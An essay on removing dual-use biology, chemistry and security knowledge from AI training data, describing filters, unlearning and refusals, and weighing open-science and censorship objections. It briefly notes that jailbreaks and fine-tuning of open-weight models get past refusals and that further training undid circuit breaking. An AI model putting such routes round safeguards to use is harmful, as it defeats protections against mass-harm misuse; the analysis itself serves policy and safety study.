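# Scientific freedom and censorship objections to removing dual-use science from AI models

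## How dual-use science is removed from AI models

Hazard filtering is the removal of documents judged dangerous from an AI model's training data before training. Developers who do this mainly target material on biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause mass harm. Much of that material is ordinary published science, so the practice raises questions of scientific freedom and censorship as well as safety.

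Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial ends, such as vaccines, and harmful ones, such as weapons. Virologists alter viruses to carry working genes into patients' cells, and what they learn about how viruses enter cells could also help someone make a virus more infectious. Chemists' studies of how organophosphate compounds block an enzyme in the nervous system contributed to both insecticides and nerve agents. In computer security, researchers can report flaws in a program to its maker for repair, but attackers can use the same flaws to break in. All of this is public at this level of detail and appears in textbooks.

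### How a model acquires knowledge, and how developers withhold it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text or other data. A training program gives a language model some text and has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Facts that appear in enough documents become encoded in the parameters because they help with prediction. If a fact is missing from the data, the model won't learn it during pretraining unless it can infer it from other facts.

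Developers who want to keep a dangerous subject from users can act before pretraining, after it, or when a user asks about the subject. The training text is too large to check by hand. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that its model Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources.

In hazard filtering, developers remove data on a hazardous subject before pretraining, which leaves the model with a knowledge gap on that subject. The most detailed public account is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They tested the models on the biology part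 of WMDP, a multiple-choice test that estimates weapons-relevant knowledge using questions that are not themselves dangerous. On a version of the test that makes clever guessing harder, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. They could still use information that a user supplied, and did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

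Unlearning alters a trained model to remove some of its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one such method, circuit breaking. In circuit breaking, the developer adds small components to the model and trains them to leave its internal activity unchanged on harmless text but push that activity in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, so that the model can no longer process the hazardous subject coherently. Under ordinary questioning, this worked about as well as filtering. But further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. The most likely explanation is that circuit breaking had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it from the model's parameters.

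Refusal means that a model, or the software around it, declines to answer even though the model may contain the knowledge. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 reports that Muse Spark, the company's large language model, answered 88.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, where random guessing would yield 25%. But Meta AI, the public assistant built on it, refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of prompts about dangerous biology. Some users get past refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt worded for that purpose. Users can also train the refusals out of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

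### How a filter decides what to drop

O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter in two stages because carefully checking each of the more than 400 million documents in their collection would have taken too much computation.

The first stage is a blocklist of suspicious terms. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as relevant to biological threats. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to the companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. A simple program then searched every document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, a little over 90% of the collection, stayed in the training data without further checks.

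Documents with two or more listed terms go on to the second stage, a classifier, which is a program that here estimates the probability that a document is hazardous. "Pathogen" is on the list, so a hospital's guide to infection control could easily reach this stage along with a paper on making a virus more transmissible. The classifier learned to distinguish such documents by training on 198,184 examples, which included papers that experts had labelled as threat-related, papers on general biology, and general text that a language model had labelled. The filter drops documents whose probability is above a set threshold and returns the rest to the training data.

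When training their models, O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, and they used the classifier less than this design suggests. They filtered the main pretraining text with the blocklist alone and dropped every document it caught, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in the version they call the weak filter, and only for the last stage of training, which drew on a smaller collection with more specialised material. There the blocklist caught 9.36% of the documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so only 4.96% were removed.

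Software sorts the documents using a blocklist drawn from papers that people first labelled as threat-related. The results therefore depend on those people's choices, since a list drawn from other papers would catch other documents.

The labelled examples involve the same kind of judgement. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment at Anthropic with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had no labelled documents on which to test their classifiers, so they generated some. For the harmless examples, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry and biology exam questions. For the harmful ones, they used answers to WMDP questions from a version of the same model without the usual refusals. In these tests, "harmful" therefore meant "like an answer to a WMDP question",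 which is one of many possible definitions.

Then there is the threshold. A lower one removes more hazardous text and more innocent text with it. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and selected 0.939, at which accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing among four answers gives 25%, they measured the effect against the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

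At this setting they found no significant drop on their tests of general science, mathematics, prose and code. They note that a developer can choose a different trade-off for a different use. Choosing 0.939 is therefore a judgment about how much danger to accept in exchange for how much science, and it can't be derived from the mathematics.

### Who filters now

Among the makers of general language models, OpenAI has confirmed most plainly that it filtered dual-use science out of training data. The model card for *gpt-oss*, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, states that OpenAI filtered their pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI took the milder step of cutting several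 biology-related datasets by about half. This reduces the model's exposure to the whole subject, including material that no filter would flag.

Meta also confirms that it filters training data, but in vaguer terms. *Scaling how we build test advanced AI*, its post about Muse Spark, lists protections that begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". The model's launch announcement connected this filtering with its refusals on biological and chemical weapons. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on the WMDP biology questions, so either Meta did not remove most of what that test measures, or the model can work out the answers by other means.

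The evidence about Google is second-hand. O'Brien and colleagues list the technical report on Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, among developers' documents that mention filtering out harmful content. Harmful content is a broader category than weapons science and may include little of it. O'Brien and colleagues add that none of the listed developers gave precise details of what they removed or how much.

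Anthropic's position is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues list the company among those that have mentioned filtering, and Chen and colleagues show that it is able to filter, but their work was an experiment on models trained for the purpose. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went through "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". This could equally describe a hazard filter or routine quality control. The company's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions removing illegal content, a category that excludes nearly all published science. These documents do not establish that any released Claude model was trained on data that had gone through a CBRN filter.

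In computer security, Anthropic has taken a different approach from filtering. It describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", which means that the company withheld extra training on those tasks, not that it removed security research from the pretraining data. The model's security skills improved anyway. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities in 79.4% of cases in one of the company's tests, close to the 80% of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos 5, but it turned its findings into working attacks on only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. With an earlier model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic went further and "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, according to a statement quoted by ITPro. The company did not name the method in that statement.

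Removal is more sweeping in biological sequence models. These learn from strings of DNA or protein much as language models learn from text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new molecules. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so developers rely on removing dangerous pathogens from the training data as the safeguard, according to Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Two cases stand out in the survey of the field by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The makers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

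Sequence data usually comes with a biological classification attached, so a developer can exclude whole groups of organisms without a blocklist or a trained classifier, but the exclusion is imprecise. Evo 2's exclusion, for example, covers the viruses of tomato plants as well as smallpox. Developers could choose many other boundaries. For their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets of proteins, ranging from all viral proteins and their close relatives to those of influenza A alone.

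Some approaches have so far been used only in research, and others have failed there. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dual-use knowledge to a small part of a model's parameters during training. The developer can then remove those parameters from the public version and keep them in a version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by having a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong information and adding the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions, possibly because biology-like text helped them guess, and the team concluded that the method offered no clear gain over filtering alone. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues tested a second classifier as an extra check on their first. It had performed best on their generated examples, but with it in place the filter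 no longer reduced the model's CBRN scores. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones, and they kept the simpler design.

People take three broad positions on whether developers should remove dual-use science from AI models. Some think science should be open by default. They argue that published research belongs in models as it does in libraries, and that anyone who wants to remove a subject must first show that the danger outweighs the loss. Others object to removal as censorship. They argue that a company should not decide in private what a source of knowledge used by millions of people may contain, even if its motives are good. A third group defends removal as prevention. They argue that a model is far harder to use for building a weapon if it never learned how than if it was only trained to refuse.

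## The open-science case against removal

The case for leaving dual-use science in AI models builds on much older arguments for open publication, which governments have partly accepted. In 1985 the US government concluded that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany protects freedom of research in its Basic Law, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes. Under such rules, anyone who wants to restrict a piece of research has to justify an exception to openness.

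In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold each other to. Under universalism, they judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. Under communism, by which Merton meant common ownership, findings belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Disinterestedness means that the profession rewards and polices its members in ways that keep private motives from distorting results. Organised scepticism means testing every belief, including those that churches or states treat as beyond question. Secrecy violates common ownership, and Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Scientists admire his talent, but the writer Aldous Huxley thought there was something selfish and anti-social about such a man.

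The case against removal depends on Merton's claim that these norms help to produce reliable knowledge. Scientists also believe the norms are right, but they could be wrong about that. The case has four arguments with different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

### Benefits that nobody can foresee

1. Nobody can tell in advance which findings will prove useful, or for what.
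2. Anyone who removes a finding as too dangerous must judge that it will do more harm than good.
3. Therefore that judgement is unreliable, and people who act on it will sometimes remove findings that would have done more good than harm.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi supported the first premise with a story about himself in *The Republic of Science* (1962). In January 1945, he appeared with Bertrand Russell on a BBC discussion programme where the panel had to name possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, forty years after its publication. Within months, the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with E = mc². Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began, since a dozen or more major discoveries still had to come first. Polanyi called the practical benefits of science "doubly unpredictable" because nobody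 can predict the steps by which science advances, and its uses are by-products of those steps.

The story is awkward for his side because the use that he and Russell failed to foresee was a weapon. If nobody can foresee the benefits of a finding, nobody can foresee all its harms either, and releasing it is as uncertain as withholding it. The argument favours openness only if the good surprises have outweighed the bad ones.

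In *Virology under the Microscope*, virologists list diseases for which their field has produced vaccines or antiviral drugs, including polio, measles, AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19. They also credit gain-of-function experiments, in which researchers make a pathogen more virulent or transmissible than its natural counterpart, with benefits. They warn that new legal restrictions could impede the response to emerging viruses. But the list covers the whole field, so it doesn't show how many of those vaccines and drugs depended on the small, dangerous part that a hazard filter is meant to catch.

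### Errors that only other people find

1. People who are sure that a claim is false, or that it is harmful, can be mistaken.
2. Other people can correct the mistake only if they are able to examine the claim.
3. Restriction reduces the number of people who can examine it.
4. Therefore restriction leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

John Stuart Mill gave this argument its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their errors through experience and discussion. They may act on a belief that has survived every opportunity to refute it, but if they forbid attempts to refute it, they lose their reason for confidence in it.

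Mill argued on four grounds that suppressing an opinion harms knowledge, even when the opinion is wrong. The silenced opinion may be true. If it is mistaken, it may still contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. If the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it. Eventually they may forget what it means and merely repeat it.

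Merton used a similar mechanism to explain why scientists commit so little fraud. He suggested that one reason is that fellow experts can check their results, and he found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people.

Mill's argument covers less dual-use science than it might seem to. He was writing about opinions, which an opponent can rebut. A method for making a virus more transmissible is dangerous because it works, and debate won't change that. His third and fourth grounds hardly apply either, since people can understand the case against nerve agents without knowing how to make them.

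The argument is much stronger against the decision to label a document hazardous. Mill expected censors to say that they were judging an opinion's usefulness rather than its truth. He replied that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion" and needs just as much discussion as the opinion itself. A developer's judgment that a document is dangerous could likewise be wrong. Yet developers that mention filtering rarely say in detail what they removed, so outside scientists have little to check.

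### Knowledge that no single reviewer has

1. Nobody understands more than a small part of science.
2. To recognise what a field needs from other fields, a person has to work in it or near it.
3. A central reviewer decides for all fields at once.
4. Therefore a central reviewer will sometimes remove findings that distant fields need, without realising it.

Polanyi compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish quickly. If the organiser divides the pieces equally and each helper works alone, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. If each helper works alone on a copy of the whole puzzle, the group does little better than its best member. The helpers are effective only if they work in sight of each other, so that each can respond as soon as someone else places a piece. If one person directs them all, the group can achieve no more than that person could. Scientists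 see each other's work through publication. Polanyi thought that if they lost access to each other's results, they would soon run out of problems to work on and progress would stop.

Polanyi also described an attempt at central direction. In 1945 the committee that distributed government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved support. He helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have ignored the result. One episode told by an opponent of the plan is weak evidence for his general rule that no central authority can improve on scientists' own choices.

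The problem he identified still applies to hazard filters. The people who label papers as threat-related know why a paper is dangerous, but not necessarily who else uses it, such as plant pathologists or vaccine chemists. Evo 2's exclusion of plant viruses along with human ones shows how a filter designed for one purpose can affect another field.

Polanyi accepted some gatekeeping, including journals' rejection of implausible papers, which he called a form of "censorship" and knew would sometimes suppress original work. He cited experiments that the physicist Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, which seemed to show hydrogen atoms delivering far more energy than theory allowed. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments but ignored them anyway, and apparently missed nothing. Polanyi could accept such decisions because scientists make them about each other's work, based on scientific merit.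 A hazard filter meets neither condition, because a company applies it and judges material by how dangerous it is.

Most scientists, however, lack the expertise in national security or the access to classified information that a sound estimate of the risk may require, as the philosophers Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) point out in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*. Researchers also build careers on publication, and publishers profit from it. Polanyi's argument therefore counts against leaving the decision to any one group, including scientists.

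### Research that the threat of restriction deters

1. Scientists avoid projects that an authority might stop or penalise.
2. If they can't tell where the limit lies, they also avoid harmless projects close to it.
3. Therefore the power to restrict research costs knowledge even if the authority never uses it.

Evans and colleagues attribute the conclusion to the philosopher David Resnik (2006), in *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research*, and explain it by the uncertainty in the second premise. Resnik still accepts many good reasons for secrecy in research, including the privacy of participants and threats to national security.

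In *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Joanna Kempner (2008) studied scientists caught in a political controversy over their grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which critics had called a waste of taxpayers' money. She interviewed 30 of the scientists and surveyed 82. The NIH had defended every grant and withdrawn none, but about half of the sample still reported removing potentially controversial words from their grant applications. A quarter had dropped whole topics from their research, and four people had moved to more secure jobs.

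These results support the claim that a threat can change research without any formal sanction. But Kempner relied on the scientists' self-reports, and critics had already publicly attacked their grants. Scientists who only know that a restriction is possible may react less strongly. The controversy also did not involve dual-use research.

A filter on training data threatens scientists much less than a hostile politician does, because it leaves their grants, jobs and publications untouched. At most, they might fear that models will never mention their work and that fewer people will find it. Authors who want models to learn their papers might then avoid blocklisted terms, much as the scientists in Kempner's study cut words from their grant applications, but her study is not evidence that anyone does this.

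### From published papers to models

All four arguments concern what scientists can publish and read. Hazard filtering leaves every paper in its journal or archive, and a virologist can still read a paper, criticise it and build on it even if their AI model has no information about it. Anyone who concludes that filtering harms science in the same way as suppression must also assume that scientists now depend on models to find and connect results, so that a gap in a model's knowledge has some of the effects of withdrawing the papers.

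This premise is a factual claim about how scientists work today, so it needs evidence from surveys or usage records. The classic texts can't supply it, because Mill, Merton and Polanyi wrote long before such models existed. Evans and colleagues don't supply it either, since they discuss the regulation of research and publication. General figures on AI use would not be enough, because a biologist who uses a model to correct her English or write a statistics script does not depend on it for information about viruses. The relevant figure is how often scientists in the affected fields learn from a model about a result they would otherwise have missed. Without that figure, the objection rests on a plausible assumption.

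How much a scientist would lose also depends on the task. A scientist who already has the paper loses little, because a filtered model can still use a passage the user supplies. A search tool could similarly fill some gaps, if the user or the model can identify what to search for.

The loss is greater when researchers don't know that the relevant paper exists. A model working from memory can't point out that a method in virology would solve a problem in gene therapy if its training data contained nothing about the method. In Polanyi's terms, people who rely on the model can't see part of the puzzle. Specialists usually know the literature of their own subject, so removal probably affects people in neighbouring fields most.

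Researchers' dependence on models is easiest to show for biological sequence models. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a mutation in a virus uses the model to calculate it and can't get the prediction by reading an article. The viral sequences remain public, so she could train an open model further on them, but that takes skill and computing power that many laboratories don't have.

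### Moral limits on free inquiry

Evans and colleagues reply to two versions of the argument for scientific autonomy. In the intrinsic version, scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake and grows best when scientists decide for themselves what to study and publish. In the instrumental version, open science is valuable for its results, above all better health, and these benefits outweigh the risks. Some of its defenders conclude that governments should never restrict the communication of research.

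Evans and colleagues reply that neither version can support "never". They imagine a laboratory that discovers an easy way to synthesise a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, which killed about three times as many people in the twentieth century as all the century's wars. Publishing the method could be catastrophic. A defender of autonomy who insisted on publication would have to hold that knowledge, or the good that generally comes of it, outweighs any possible harm, which Evans and colleagues find implausible. Selgelid had already argued in *A Tale of Two Studies* that some scientific research should not be published. In extreme cases, he and his co-authors would allow a government to restrict the information to people who need it to develop protection.

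The imagined case refutes the absolute claim, since one convincing counterexample is enough. It does not justify any particular filter. The case combines an extreme danger with a new and easy method, while a filter screens millions of documents, most of which have neither feature and many of which have been public for years.

Evans and colleagues themselves warn against moving from the extreme case to a general policy of weighing harms against benefits. People will blame a regulator for a catastrophe it failed to prevent, but will rarely credit it with a cure that came years later from research it allowed. Regulators therefore tend to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits. An AI developer has a similar incentive, since the public would blame it if its model helped someone start an epidemic. But the developer also sells the model, and may lose customers who find gaps in it. Which pressure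 is stronger probably varies with the subject, and the commercial pressure is weaker in virology because few customers will notice a gap there.

Evans and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon to separate dangerous speech from unwelcome speech. A government that bans bomb-making instructions leaves citizens free to decide what to believe, while one that bans the advocacy of revolution makes that decision for them, even if the ban would prevent as much violence. On this view, free people could agree to restrict technical data for starting a pandemic, but could reasonably refuse to let officials suppress climate research for its politically inconvenient conclusions.

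Mill would protect the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor when it appears in the press, but would allow punishment for someone who says it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

His discussion of poisons comes closer to dual-use science. If people bought poisons only to commit murder, he wrote, a government would be right to prohibit them. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, so a restriction aimed at murderers also affects legitimate buyers. He accepted warning labels, because every buyer must want to know that a substance is poisonous. He rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because that would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose.

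For AI models, this favours giving identified researchers access over removing the knowledge for everyone. But a register works mainly by making it easier to catch a criminal afterwards. That is reasonable protection against a poisoner, who kills a few people, but poor protection against someone who releases a contagious virus.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that moral limits on science should apply to its subjects as well as its methods. He writes that even people with complete faith in science accept limits on its methods, since they condemn the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. His example of a subject that should be limited is research into the natural capacities of disadvantaged groups. According to *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, he argues that such research is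 likely to encourage further injustice in a prejudiced society, and that scientists then have a duty to refrain from it whatever the results would be. *The Nation* reports that he denies that truths with dangerous social implications have intrinsic worth, and that he wants a democratic procedure to set research priorities.

Other philosophers dispute Kitcher's argument. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* rejects some of its key premises. *Two Millian Arguments* suggests that open critical dialogue, as the philosopher Helen Longino describes it, could address the injustice without restricting anyone's research. That answer is weaker for weapons research, because criticism can expose the bias in a study of intelligence but can't make a pathogen less contagious. Kitcher's conclusion that inquiry has moral limits is therefore easier to defend for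 weapons science than for the research he had in mind.

His argument gives much less support to the way developers filter. The duty he describes belongs to scientists, who decide about their own work. According to the Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he is also reluctant to ban research by law, because a ban would make people suspect that someone was hiding an uncomfortable truth. Removing material from a model without disclosing it invites the same suspicion.

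### Which arguments remain as reasons for caution

The argument from dispersed knowledge is the strongest. It does not depend on openness always being right, so the smallpox example does not refute it, and even a careful developer is likely to make the mistake it describes. The harm from these mistakes depends on how much scientists rely on models. Developers can make fewer such mistakes by asking researchers in neighbouring fields to review what a filter removes, and by drawing the filter's boundaries narrowly.

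Mill used the argument from error to oppose suppressing opinions. Applied to AI models, it gives little reason to keep a dangerous protocol in a model, since experts can still check the published paper. It is a strong reason to let outsiders examine the filter, because only they can correct its mistakes, whether or not scientists depend on models.

Unforeseeable benefits are a weaker reason to keep dual-use science in AI models, because the same science could also cause unforeseeable harms. When the known danger is mass death, the chance of some unknown benefit isn't enough to justify keeping it. That chance matters more in borderline cases, such as general work on how viruses enter cells, where the known danger is smaller and there are many possible uses.

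Deterrence is the objection least relevant to what developers now do, because leaving research out of a model's training data puts nobody's grant or career at risk. It would become a serious objection if a government or funding agency began using a filter's results to decide which research to support or publish.

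## Whether removing knowledge from a model is censorship

The censorship objection is that a company decides for people, in private, which subjects a model will lack. This is separate from the open-science arguments, which concern what people lose as a result. Critics argue that people would call it censorship if a government removed a subject from a library, and that it is still censorship when a company removes one from a model.

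The word "censorship" matters because most people think censorship is wrong unless there is a special reason for it. People who call the removal censorship therefore expect the developer to justify it, while those who call it editing or data cleaning expect the critic to show that it does harm.

### What counts as censorship

On the narrowest view, only governments censor, so a company that filters by its own choice is never a censor. Elford (2026) observes in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?* that debate about free speech has moved away from focusing only on the state. It can also be hard to tell who acted. When a publisher or film studio suppresses a work, people first ask whether a government did it or the company gave in to pressure, according to Ex Urbe's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*.

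Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* that censors could misuse AI safety methods. They start from a dictionary definition of censorship, in which an authority limits the ideas that people may express and keeps communications from the public because of the ideas in them. They count both governments and AI developers as possible censors. Hazard filtering fits this definition poorly. A developer has authority over its model but not over what virologists publish, and it leaves out a laboratory method because of what someone could do with it, regardless of any ideas the method supports. Ball and Hackemann also give a looser definition for AI, in which censorship makes specific information inaccessible to users. Filtering meets that definition, but so does refusing to explain how to build a bomb, which is the kind of safeguard they want to keep.

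In *Private Censorship* (2023), the philosopher Messina starts with the idea that a censor intentionally prevents people from expressing or accessing something, or makes it burdensome for them to do so. He finds this too broad, because it would cover a professor who marks students down for speaking without raising a hand, and every editor who rejects an article. He therefore limits censorship to the "attempted suppression of expressive content" on the grounds that the content is dangerous, threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or harms the suppressor's material interests.

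This definition doesn't mention governments, and a filter for weapons knowledge fits the first reason almost exactly. The definition also covers attempts, and most censorship fails, so a developer can't reject the label by pointing out that the paper is still in the journal. The definition fits filters for biological sequence models less well, because a viral genome in a database doesn't express anyone's thoughts.

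*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines scientific censorship as obstructing particular scientific ideas from reaching an audience "for reasons other than low scientific quality". By this definition, developers censor a paper if they drop it from the training data because they consider it dangerous, but not if they drop it because the text is garbled.

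Neither definition makes censorship wrong in every case. Messina imagines television executives who cut a scene that shows, step by step, how to make a bomb from household goods, and then shows the bomb being used at a political rally much like a real one about to take place. He writes that if the broadcast had a 99% chance of leading to violence, the executives would be censoring and would be right to do so. Developers are far less certain about any one document among hundreds of millions. The example establishes that private censorship can be justified, but a developer would still have to show that its own filter is justified.

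A review in the Washington Examiner, *Does it take a government to censor?*, criticizes Messina's definition of censorship for covering both harmless and worrying editorial decisions. The criticism is fair, because knowing that a decision meets the definition doesn't help anyone judge whether to worry about it.

In *Silencing oneself, silencing others*, the anthropologist Candea (2019) takes up the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's explanation of why people keep arguing about the word "censorship". Every profession rules some things out, so some silencing is unavoidable, and people call it censorship when they think the wrong group is doing it. Many Americans are content for librarians to choose a library's books but would object if the government chose them. Candea concludes that people call expertise censorship when they regard it as illegitimate. On this account, a critic who calls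 hazard filtering censorship is mainly denying that AI companies are entitled to decide what to filter.

### Open refusal and silent omission

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) divides censorship in language models into two kinds. In hard censorship, the model openly refuses to answer, gives a stock reply or returns an error. In soft censorship, it answers but silently leaves out something notable, such as accusations of genocide when describing Joseph Stalin. Clark and colleagues instead use "hard" for censorship through official power and "soft" for censorship through social punishments such as ostracism.

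Hazard filtering is closer to silent omission. When asked about a missing subject, a filtered model may admit ignorance, guess, or give a general answer that leaves out the important part. The last two look like ordinary answers, whereas a refusal at least tells users that there is something to look for elsewhere.

It is also hard to tell whether anyone intended an omission. A model may lack a paper's content because a filter dropped the paper, a paywall kept it out of the training data, or it appeared there too rarely for the model to learn it. Noels and colleagues concede that outsiders often can't establish intent, and they use the word censorship without requiring intent. Messina's definition does require a reason, so anyone who applies it has to know how the developer chose the data.

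*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, draws a different distinction, between global and local censorship. Global censorship covers refusals that developers share, such as refusing to give instructions for weapons. Local censorship reflects one developer's policy, such as R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. The two overlap in practice. The researchers found that a model from OpenAI also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, largely because many of the prompts were unsafe in themselves.

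Agreement among developers counts somewhat in favour of removing weapons knowledge, because companies under rival governments are unlikely to share a political motive. But if every model had the same gap, users could not get around it by switching models, as they can when R1 gives them a party line.

### The case that removal is censorship

A hazard filter removes documents because of what they tell the reader, unlike a filter for length or duplication. The developer justifies the removal by the danger of the information, and censors have applied that justification too broadly before. Messina recalls the American socialist Charles Schenck, whom the government jailed under the Espionage Act for a pamphlet urging men to resist the draft. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, comparing the pamphlet to falsely shouting fire in a theatre.

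The developer also has power over many readers at once. Ball and Hackemann describe a market dominated by a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. They cite a Reuters survey in six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% of respondents between 2024 and 2025, and looking for information became the main use. They class filtering before training as the deepest form of control.

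When a filter drops a virologist's paper from a model's training data, nobody notifies her or the model's users. By contrast, when the American network CBS cut a musical short about Chinese censorship from one of its dramas, viewers saw an on-screen notice stating that CBS had censored the content. If the classifier misjudged the paper, the virologist has no way to appeal and probably never finds out.

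### The case that it is not

Liberals usually understand censorship as silencing someone who wants to speak. Candea describes the idea as a restriction that an outside power wrongfully imposes on an unwilling person. A developer who leaves a virologist's paper out of a model's training data does not silence her, because the paper stays in the journal. The developer does not silence the model either, since it could not answer questions about virology before the developer chose its data. Readers can still get the paper, and they never had a right to have a company teach its product any particular subject.

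Messina argues that people can treat others badly without violating their rights. In his example, a restaurant owner hires her unreliable cousin over better applicants. None of those applicants had a right to the job, but she still treated them badly. A developer could similarly wrong its users by leaving them ignorant for poor reasons, even if it owed them no particular knowledge.

Developers select what goes into every training set. They routinely remove duplicates, personal data, adult sites and boilerplate text, and one common method counts "dirty words". If all of this were censorship, every model would be censored and the word would be useless. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to any omission, but not to Messina or Clark and colleagues, whose definitions depend on the reason for the omission. A developer also can't cite lack of space, as a newspaper editor can, because a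 paper of 10,000 tokens would take up one billionth of a training set of 10 trillion. The developer leaves the paper out to keep the model from learning its contents.

### Selectors and censors

Librarians faced this problem long before AI developers did, because no library can hold every book. In 1953 the American librarian Lester Asheim proposed a way to distinguish legitimately rejecting a book from censoring it, in his essay *Not Censorship But Selection*. Pinnell-Stevens, who applies the essay to the internet in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, regards it as the definitive statement of the distinction.

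Asheim did not think librarians could excuse themselves by saying they control only one library, since in a small town it may be the only real source of books. He also doubted that censorship could be judged by how much a rejection limited readers' access. By that test, a small-town library that failed to buy an expensive scholarly book would be a censor, while a city library that rejected a book of minority political opinion would not. He suspected most people would think the reverse.

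Asheim found no difference in the standards either, because both sides consider the author's purpose, the quality of the work and its likely effect on readers. But selectors apply these standards to find reasons to keep a book, while censors apply them to find reasons to reject it. Few books are faultless, so someone who looks only for faults will reject much that is worth keeping. Censors also tend to judge a book by isolated words, and to worry about its effect on "the weak, the warped, and the irrational" when they should consider a sensible adult. Asheim knew that people flatter themselves about their motives, so he wanted to check their claims against their conduct.

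Suppose a developer runs a paper on how a virus binds to human cells through a quality filter, which scores how useful the text is to learn from. The paper will probably pass unless bad scanning has garbled it. This kind of filtering is close to what Asheim's selector does, although a crude quality filter that rejects pages for single words makes the censor's mistake.

A hazard filter scores only how dangerous a document is. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their main training text with a blocklist alone, which judges documents by isolated words. Their classifier is more discerning, but it also ignores a document's value, so a dangerous paper gets the same score whether or not vaccine researchers badly need it.

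By Asheim's test, hazard filtering is closer to censorship than to selection, and filtering with a blocklist alone is the closest to censorship. A developer could make filtering more like selection by also having someone assess the scientific value of borderline papers.

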